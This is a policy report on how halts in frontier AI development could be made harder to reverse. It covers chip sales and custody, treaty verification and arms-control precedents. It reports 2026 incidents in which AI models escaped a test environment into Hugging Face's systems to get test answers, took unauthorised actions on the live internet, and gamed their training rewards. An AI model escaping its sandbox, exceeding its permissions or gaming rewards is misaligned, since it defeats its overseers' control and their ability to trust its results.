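# Ways to make a developer's or nation's AI restraint harder to reverse

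## What makes a halt in AI development easy or hard to reverse?

Restraint in AI development is a decision by a company or nation to stop or slow work on frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, when it could otherwise continue. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for safety reasons, and each restarted most of it within weeks. They could do so because a developer that only stops training keeps everything it needs to start again. Proposals to make restraint harder to reverse would take some of those things away or make them slow to get back.

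The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, which is broader than a decision to halt. A company can decide to halt without having much of this ability. It may stop for two weeks but have no way to stay stopped once a rival pulls ahead.

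### What a developer keeps when it stops

Developing a frontier model requires training compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power to run them. The term can also mean the number of operations a training run uses. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the American firm Nvidia. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which developers store as files. They also save copies, called checkpoints, during training.

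The developer also needs code that keeps thousands of chips working together, training data, and practice tasks for RL, called environments. It needs skilled staff, and part of their skill is tacit knowledge that they learned by doing and from colleagues, and that nobody has fully written down. The work must also be legal.

A halt changes very little of this. The company can use the same chips for inference (answering customers' queries) and earn money from them until it wants them for training again. The weights stay on disk, so training can resume from a saved checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company did this in February 2026, after it saw signs that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the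 problem began.

Code and data can be in better condition after a halt than before it. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of those in use as faulty, and put them back once engineers had fixed them. Reassigned staff can also return to their old work. That spring the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning, and by early summer most had.

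Legal permission is the one item that a developer cannot restore itself, but a government can restore it quickly. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, then restored it, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The suspension affected the use of models, not training, but it is still a reason not to assume that legal barriers last.

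### Resumption time and breakout time

Discussions of reversing a halt use two measures of delay that are easy to confuse. Resumption time is how long frontier development would take, after a decision to end restraint, to return to where it stood when it stopped. Breakout time is how long an actor would need to get from what an agreement permits to the capability it forbids. The second term comes from nuclear arms control, where negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

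Suppose that, under an agreement forbidding any model that can do AI research on its own, a country stops training and sells most of its chips. If it would need nine months to buy new chips and get back to its old position, its resumption time is nine months. If building the forbidden model would then take another six months, its breakout time is fifteen months. A country that has never trained a frontier model has no resumption time, but it still has a breakout time, perhaps of several years.

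Rivals care mostly about breakout time because it limits their response window, the time a complying party has to respond to a secret advance before it is too late. If inspectors in the example took four months to notice the cheating, the other side would have eleven months left. Better inspection can therefore improve safety as much as a slower restart.

The length of a pause is a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse. A company can pause development for a year and still be able to restart in a week.

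### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the other was a stronger research prototype. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

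OpenAI restarted its work piecemeal. It fairly quickly reopened a restricted path for executing code, then reviewed its workloads one at a time, letting some resume under new controls and holding others back for changes. It gave priority to safety and alignment work (getting models to behave as their developers intend) when moving work to more secure environments. On 28 August it restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, as it reported four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026).

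Anthropic's pause followed incidents in which its Claude models, during cybersecurity tests, got into real computer systems or took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and for several weeks paused the reinforcement learning (RL) environments it judged riskier. In that time it built a classifier, a program that detects and blocks attempts to escape the test environment. By 31 August most RL was running again. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending an updated classifier.

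At both companies, the restart was held up by the company's own safety requirement. The chips, weights, code and staff remained in place, and no law prevented a restart. Either firm could probably have resumed within days of dropping its new requirements, though neither has published such a figure. Only OpenAI took a further step, saying in a disclosure about the incident, quoted by Nolan, that its prototype had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. Encryption only stops people who don't have the key, and OpenAI did not report giving the key to anyone else.

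The pauses did set OpenAI back. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release of its next model, Astra, had slipped by some weeks, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Outsiders had little chance to check any of this, because OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended and Anthropic disclosed its own once most of the work had resumed. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Axios wrote in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that neither company was stopping.

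Anthropic slowed down again in the autumn, this time without an incident to prompt it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and shifted more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. A postponed start is even easier to reverse than an interrupted run, since the company can bring the date forward.

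### What the laboratory heads endorsed

By then "pacing" had become the industry's word for slowing down. It came from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures within about a day, and Simon Willison quotes a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

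The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They wanted the option of slowing down later, but their request does not cover how to maintain a slowdown once it has begun.

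On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slowdown in earnest. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face break-in suggested to him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps:

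- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
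- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The blogger Rod Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

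Amodei's plan would do little to lengthen resumption time. He states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and no step in his plan calls for a company to give up chips, weights or staff. Evaluators inside a company could notice a restart early, which would give a rival more time to respond, but they could not slow the restart. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators would achieve even the discipline Amodei hopes for. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

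Limits on the rate of progress would be harder to reverse if they became law, because a company would then need the law changed before it could return to full speed. The third step, international agreement, is the easiest to reverse. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses up to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He likens the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. Such an agreement deliberately leaves each side's capacity in place.

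Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability, but those who began the only unilateral pauses so far could have ended them in days. He has since ruled out anything stronger for now. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and proposes legislation with speed limits and compulsory testing.

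Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a year or two of slowdown is far too little. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he argues that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and that because this is longer than the American lead over China, it requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if talks failed and China raced ahead. These two aims conflict, because a pause that the United States could undo in a week would be a weak signal, but one that took years to undo would keep the country from resuming when it needed to if the talks collapsed.

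### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Disarmament negotiators have faced this problem for decades. At their 2000 review conference, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, adopted thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. One step applied a principle of irreversibility to nuclear disarmament and arms reductions, but the members did not define the term. David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo took it up in 2011 for VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, and researchers at King's College London later continued the work. They treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. No state can unlearn how to build a bomb, so a determined government can always rearm, and disarmament is harder to reverse the more time, money and effort rearming would take. A state that takes warheads off its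 missiles and stores them nearby can put them back quickly. Rearming is harder if the state has dismantled the warheads, and harder still if it has also turned the nuclear material into reactor fuel and closed the plants that made it. By that standard, the AI pauses of 2026 are easy to reverse, like storing warheads near their missiles.

A developer or nation could make its halt harder to reverse in several ways. It could sell or scrap its training chips, or place them in third-party custody, where someone other than the owner holds the chips or the keys needed to run them. It could delete the weights of its best models, though this achieves little for an open-weight model, since others may already have downloaded copies. It could dissolve the research teams that hold the tacit knowledge. Or it could keep its chips, weights and teams but bind itself by a company charter, a national law or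 a treaty. The delays from several such measures do not simply add up, because a developer can rebuild several things at once. Algorithmic progress during the halt can also shorten the delays, because better methods achieve the same capability with less compute.

Three tests apply to each measure. The first is how much time it adds to the days or weeks that a restart takes anyway. The second is whether outsiders can verify that the developer has carried it out, since a rival has no reason to hold back in response to a sacrifice it cannot see. The third is its downsides, which include the money and safety research the developer gives up and the harm that follows if the halt turns out to be a mistake and nobody can end it in time.

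## How much delay does selling or scrapping training chips add?

If a company gives up its training chips and later changes its mind, the delay depends mostly on how quickly it can rent or buy replacements. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a company with enough money would need about two months if it could rent a large block of chips, and six months to a year if it had to buy its own. The delay reaches several years only if the company cannot rent and has also given up its buildings and power supply, or if chip factories have stopped production.

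### Four ways to give up chips

"Getting rid of" chips can mean selling them, leasing them out, switching them off or destroying them.

Selling training chips leaves the world with as much compute as before, and factories keep adding more. The buyer can start training as soon as it has installed the chips. Few companies other than AI developers and their cloud providers have a use for 100,000 training chips, so a developer that sells them to slow AI down may well speed up a rival. The seller can also spend the proceeds on a restart.

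A lease has the same effect on rivals while it lasts, but the owner can get the chips back by giving notice and waiting. If the owner keeps a data centre but switches it off, nobody can use the chips, and restarting it means restoring power, testing the machines and replacing those that fail. Nobody has reported restarting a frontier-scale site this way, but it would probably take days or weeks, or longer if the electricity supplier had promised the power to someone else.

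Only destruction shrinks the world's stock of compute. For the owner it causes the same wait as a sale, without the proceeds.

| What the owner does | Who can use the capacity afterwards | How the owner gets it back | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the site off | Nobody | Restores power, tests and repairs | Days to weeks |
| Leases the chips out | The tenant | Gives notice and waits | 3 to 6 months |
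| Sells the chips, keeps the building | The buyer | Rents or buys others | 2 months renting, 6 to 11 buying |
| Destroys the chips, keeps the building | Nobody | Rents or buys others | The same |
| Gives up chips, building and power connection | Depends on who takes them over | Rents, or builds again | 2 months renting, 1 to 4 years building |

The two-month figure assumes that a cloud provider has enough chips free. If so, a developer that sells its chips but can still rent cloud capacity has lost little. Many developers already rent much of their compute and have no chips to sell. They can only let a contract lapse, and the provider then rents the chips to another customer.

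### The Colossus leases

The largest recent handover of capacity by a frontier developer had nothing to do with restraint, but it shows that chips one developer gives up can go to another. SpaceX absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026, and in May it leased its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares both companies' filings. The first announcement covered more than 220,000 GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. By June the deal covered about 325,000 across Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month.

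Those numbers overstate how much training capacity SpaceX gave up. Musk wrote that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, in a post quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). Colossus 1 had also been awkward to use. Bloomberg found that SpaceX ran into mismatched chips and slow connections when it tried to link the site to its other data centres, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

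Anthropic gained a good deal from the lease. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic had been so short of compute that it made subscribers use up their allowances faster at busy hours. Even if SpaceX had leased out the site to slow AI development, the lease would have relieved a direct competitor's worst shortage.

Musk said that SpaceX had asked for a short lease on its chips because it might need the compute again. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, so SpaceX would have waited at most about six months to get the chips back. The two companies later enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month and postponed the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. If SpaceX had decided at the start of December 2026 to take everything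 back, it would have recovered the first part in early April 2027 and the rest at the end of May.

SpaceX could probably have trained elsewhere before then. It had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity running by the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). A developer that leases out one site while building others may not be slowing down at all.

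The rental income may discourage a return to training more than the notice period does. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from those rentals, and that Musk had sidelined some of the company's own AI projects. Taking the chips back would mean giving up that income, but this is a deterrent only as long as renting pays better than training.

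Outsiders could not follow the arrangement closely. Cape Fear Advisors found that no SpaceX filing after the June prospectus named Anthropic, and the longer terms came out only in October, when Anthropic filed to go public. For months, a rival relying on SpaceX's filings would have had the wrong date for the earliest possible restart.

In November the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease with SpaceX on about 50,000 H200s, a model slightly newer than the H100. SpaceX was already offering them to new tenants from early 2027 for about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the going rate, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. At that price, renting the whole cluster would cost about $180 million a month. If a developer gave up a cluster for safety reasons, the landlord would likewise offer it to new tenants unless the developer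 could prevent that.

### How long replacement takes

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates how long developers need to obtain compute at different scales. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, and some cloud companies let customers reserve them just days ahead. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, or two to three if it needs its own large power plant.

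Frontier training needs far more than a few thousand GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice achieves perhaps 30% of that. At that rate, the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is returning, which calculate about as fast as H100s, would take nearly 13 months to repeat the run. The 325,000 GPUs of the June lease would take about two months. Renting can therefore restore a developer's position quickly only if the market can supply a very large block of GPUs at once.

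In 2026 such blocks were scarce. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reported in April that the shortage had reached Nvidia itself. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that frontier compute was so short that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity. Yet Anthropic announced its lease on 6 May, and SpaceX planned to bring the capacity online over May and June, which is where the two-month figure above comes from. Another developer might have to wait much longer for a landlord with that much spare capacity.

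The shortage may be easing, but it is too early to tell. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12 in November. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows prices for two Blackwell models moving in opposite directions in the same week.

A developer that has to buy chips would probably wait longer than the half year that Epoch AI estimates from purchases of older chips. In a shortage, its order would go to the back of the queue. It would then have to install the chips. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. A developer that had kept its building would need only part of that time, and could do some of the work while it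 waited for delivery. A reasonable range for the total delay is six to eleven months.

Rebuilding the site takes longer. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but reaching full size can take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. The fastest planned schedule for a site that uses a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 12 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses this figure to estimate how quickly a country outside a treaty could catch up.

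Getting electricity for a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts construction of the shell at 18 to 24 months in most US markets, but cites a national average wait of four years for power. A developer that wanted to slow its own restart would therefore add more delay by giving up its grid connection than by selling its chips. It could still avoid the wait by using gas turbines on site, as OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, did at first.

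### What the owner pays

A gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to the building, cooling, land and labour, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A company that destroys the chips but keeps the building loses whatever the hardware is still worth.

Accountants assume that chips lose value quickly, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that chips keep their value too long. In 2026, however, the rental price of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September, because companies could not get enough of the newer models (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). By mid-October, one index of actual transactions stood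 at $2.74 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

Even at the lower price, an owner that switched off 100,000 H100s would forgo about $2.4 billion a year in rent, before subtracting electricity and staff costs, and its chips would fall behind newer ones. A developer that sells its chips when prices are high avoids most of these losses, but that is also when the sale helps a rival most.

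A developer that rents computing capacity must keep paying for it until it can end the agreement, even if the machines sit idle because it has stopped both training and serving customers. If Anthropic had decided at the start of December to stop using the capacity it rents from SpaceX, it would still have owed about $12 billion by early April, when it could leave the first agreement, and more under the second until the end of May.

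### Stopping chip production everywhere

All of these delays assume that chip factories keep working. If they stopped, nobody could buy new chips, and sales would only transfer existing ones between owners. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes such a stop, which it calls a "chip production moratorium". Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours an international halt.

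Barnett and colleagues base their argument on the fact that only a few dozen advanced factories, called fabs, make the world's AI chips. Each fab is expensive, large and fragile. Rival states could use satellites and monitor electricity use to check that a fab had closed, without learning what anyone was doing inside a data centre. Barnett and colleagues therefore rate the verified closure of fabs as ready to use now, but think many ways of monitoring chip use still need considerable work. They believe a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research, if it starts early enough.

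A more drastic proposal would dismantle the whole chip supply chain. Governments would close the leading fabs, nearly all of which are run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. They would also close the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They could also close ASML's German lens supplier, Zeiss, and the North Carolina mines that supply very pure quartz for making silicon. They would then remove the chips already in data centres, compensating the companies and paying a premium to anyone who handed in unregistered chips. The United States and China would have to agree first, and inspectors would check that nobody was rebuilding, partly by tracking people who had worked in the industry.

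Rebuilding would take years. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for ASML's machines, and that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. Both estimates assume ASML is still in business. If it were not, someone would first have to relearn how to make its machines. ASML shipped its first extreme ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until 2019. A second attempt would go faster if the drawings and some of the engineers survived, but nobody has published a good estimate of how long it would take.

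Closing the fabs does little to reduce the stock of existing chips, which wear out slowly. If a share *f* of the chips fails each year and none are replaced, (1 − *f*)ᵗ of them remain after *t* years. Meta reported 220 interruptions from faults in GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. If every such fault had ruined a chip, about 9% would fail each year and half would be gone in a little over seven years. Technicians can repair many of these faults, so the true rate is lower. At 3% a year, half the chips would still work after almost 23 years. Owners normally retire chips much sooner because better ones arrive, but no better chips would arrive under a moratorium.

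Developers could also do more training with the same stock of chips. Epoch AI expects companies could keep increasing their training runs fivefold a year for one or two years by taking compute from other uses, and better algorithms would let them do more with that compute. The estimate of decades therefore holds only if production stops before the chips needed for dangerous AI exist. Barnett and colleagues thought in 2025 that those chips might not exist yet, but they also cited a forecast of tenfold growth in AI compute within two years. On that forecast, the stock is already about five times larger than when they wrote. A moratorium now would also need controls on existing chips, and so would lose the easy verification that made it attractive.

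Critics' main objection to dismantling is that medicine, finance, science and engineering depend on computing, and that governments would be closing an industry worth trillions of dollars. Supporters answer that consumers would lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops have improved only slowly in recent years. This underrates the damage, because the same fabs make the processors in phones and laptops, and closing them would stop replacements as well as improvements. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks alone came to 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

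Some countries would also lose more than others. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany would lose some of their most valuable companies, while China, whose chipmakers are years behind, would give up less unless it closed its own fabs too. Some supporters concede that the plan weakens with every year of delay, because chips spread and it becomes more likely that some will be missed. Even so, it is the only version of giving up chips that would slow every developer at once, and by years rather than months.

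### What battleship and bomber treaties required

Past arms control treaties have distinguished between selling, storing and destroying weapons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and other capital ships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and required the three largest navies to scrap dozens that they had built or begun. It also forbade all five countries to give or sell warships to any foreign navy, which closed the loophole that makes selling chips such a weak restraint.

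The treaty also defined scrapping. Within six months the owner had to make a ship unfit for war by removing its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and turrets, along with either its side armour or its main engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target. There were no inspectors, so governments relied on official notices, their naval attachés and the press, which was usually enough because a battleship is hard to hide.

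Partly disarming a ship was easier to reverse than scrapping it. Under a follow-up treaty of 1930, Japan kept the battleship *Hiei* as a training ship after removing one turret, its side armour and much of its boiler power. Once the treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, Japan rebuilt it as a full battleship in about three years. New battleships took somewhat longer. The United States took three and a half years to build *North Carolina*, from October 1937 to April 1941, and Japan took just over four years to build *Yamato*.

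Some of that delay arose because the treaty, besides scrapping old ships, had largely stopped the construction of new battleships, and the industries that supplied them shrank. When Britain rearmed, its steelworks could not make enough armour plate, so it ordered some from Czechoslovakia. For AI, this favours stopping chip production over scrapping chips, because a developer that scraps its chips while the fabs are running can replace them in under a year.

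START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, had stricter rules for bombers. To eliminate one, its owner had to cut off the tail, remove the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two. The cuts through the fuselage had to be in places that were plainly not joints, so that nobody could bolt the aircraft back together. The United States left the pieces of its B-52s in the Arizona desert for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them.

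Nobody has put one of those aircraft back together. The US Air Force did return a B-52 to service in 2016 after less than two years' work, but it had stored that bomber intact in the same desert. Replacing a destroyed bomber with a new design takes far longer. The air force chose a builder for the B-21 in 2015, and the aircraft first flew in 2023.

Shredding can thoroughly destroy a chip, but it is harder to count the chips that exist. Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment but not whether the racks inside are full, and an owner could shred broken chips while hiding working ones. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors would need sales records and serial numbers for the rest to know what share of the stock had been shredded. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid countries from destroying chips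 without oversight.

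## Can a third party hold the chips?

A third party could hold a developer's chips today, using seals, cameras and inspectors. But if the chips stay in the owner's country, that country's government can take them back at any time and have them training again within days or weeks, so the arrangement mainly gives other countries a warning. Holding the chips abroad can delay a restart by months, because the owner has to replace them if the host country won't return them. Locks that stop a chip from working without outside permission could cause a similar delay, but the chips in today's data centres don't have them.

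Custody can take four forms. The owner can switch the chips off and let inspectors seal them, send them to another country, keep using them in a few facilities where inspectors watch, or run them under licences that an outside body must keep renewing. The table gives rough estimates of how each arrangement would end if a government decided to resume frontier training. The estimates assume inspectors are on site or watching live cameras.

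| Form of custody | What the owner does to end it | When outsiders know | Time until training can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage at home | Breaks the seals and sends the inspectors away | Within hours | Days to weeks from the racks, 1 to 3 months from a warehouse |
| Custody abroad | Asks the host, or replaces the chips | When it asks | 1 to 4 months if the host agrees; otherwise 2 months renting, 6 to 11 buying |
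| Monitored facilities at home | Starts a forbidden run | Hours to days | Hours |
| Control by licence | Asks the licensing body, or replaces the chips | When it asks | Minutes if the body agrees; otherwise 2 months renting, 6 to 11 buying |

### Sealed storage

To put a cluster into sealed storage, inspectors would first record the serial numbers and test a sample of the chips to check that they work. Technicians would then shut down the servers and disconnect the power. The inspectors would leave cameras running and fix numbered seals to the racks or the doors, which would show if someone had been in but wouldn't prevent entry.

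To restart, the owner would cut the seals and reconnect the power. This would probably take days or weeks if the racks had stayed in place. Racks stored in a warehouse would have to be reinstalled, but that can also be quick. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI had begun training at Colossus 1 19 days after the first rack arrived, though the building was already prepared. Live cameras would reveal the restart within hours. If inspectors only checked the seals on monthly visits, the cluster could be running before anyone noticed.

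North Korea showed that seals can do little once a government no longer wants them. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, it froze operations at its small Yongbyon reactor and at the plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and it stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the freeze. About 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed in sealed cans in a pond at Yongbyon. North Korea was supposed to let the rods be shipped abroad later, but they never left.

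The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002 US officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, which the seals at Yongbyon did not cover, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. In late December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor about two months later, separated the plutonium from the stored rods during 2003, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

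The inspectors warned other countries immediately, but none managed to use the warning. If the rods had gone abroad as planned, North Korea would have had to run its reactor for several years to replace the plutonium in them. The freeze did more lasting harm to the two unfinished reactors, which decayed so badly that North Korea never completed them. An unfinished data centre might also be hard to complete later, because its builders and promised electricity would go to other projects.

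### Sending the chips abroad

An owner that sends its chips abroad can leave them switched off in a warehouse or keep using them over the internet. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest the second arrangement for a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. The United States would house a large number of chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. With an ordinary deposit, the owner can wait until it gets the deposit back and then break its promise, but chips used remotely never need to be returned.

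Patell and Guest also see difficulties. A deposit large enough to matter may be politically impossible, and one that looks large today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. A country with strong enough armed forces could take the chips back. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike the host and its original target at the same time.

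If the aim is to halt training, the host would also have to check what the owner does remotely, since the owner could otherwise train on the hosted chips as easily as at home. Storing the chips unused would avoid this problem, but the owner would then earn nothing from them.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined storage at home with removal abroad. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. US officials estimated that it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. Iran took out some 13,000 centrifuges and stored them in a hall at its Natanz plant, where the IAEA monitored them. It kept enriching with 5,060 and left another 1,044 in place, without uranium, at Fordow, an underground site. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium, and agreed to keep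 no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Together these steps lengthened the time needed to make enough uranium for a bomb to about a year.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then dropped them one at a time. In November 2019 it began feeding uranium into the centrifuges at Fordow within days of announcing that it would. Around then it put back advanced centrifuges that it had taken out of service at Natanz, which took a few months at most. It could not get back the uranium it had shipped to Russia, so it had to enrich a new stock. That stock passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019 and reached about a tonne by February 2020, roughly a tenth of what Iran had shipped out.

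But Iran didn't need to rebuild the whole stock. It enriched uranium to a much higher level and installed newer centrifuges. In early 2023 a senior US official put the breakout time at about 12 days, far shorter than before the deal. Iran also cut back inspectors' access in 2021 and removed 27 of their cameras in 2022, after which the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

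Sending enriched uranium abroad delayed Iran more than storing centrifuges at home did, but neither measure kept it from getting better at enrichment. Third-party custody of AI chips would have the same weakness if the owner's researchers kept finding ways to train with fewer chips.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan for AI chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It would keep the chips in their home countries and leave many of them running. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the inspections, subject to either country's veto.

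The draft treaty covers any group of chips, in one place or linked by a fast network, with more capacity than 16 H100s. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find all such clusters, gather them in facilities it had declared to the technical body, and hand over a register of their locations and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The chips would remain their owners' property. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into them, and their owners would then use the chips remotely.

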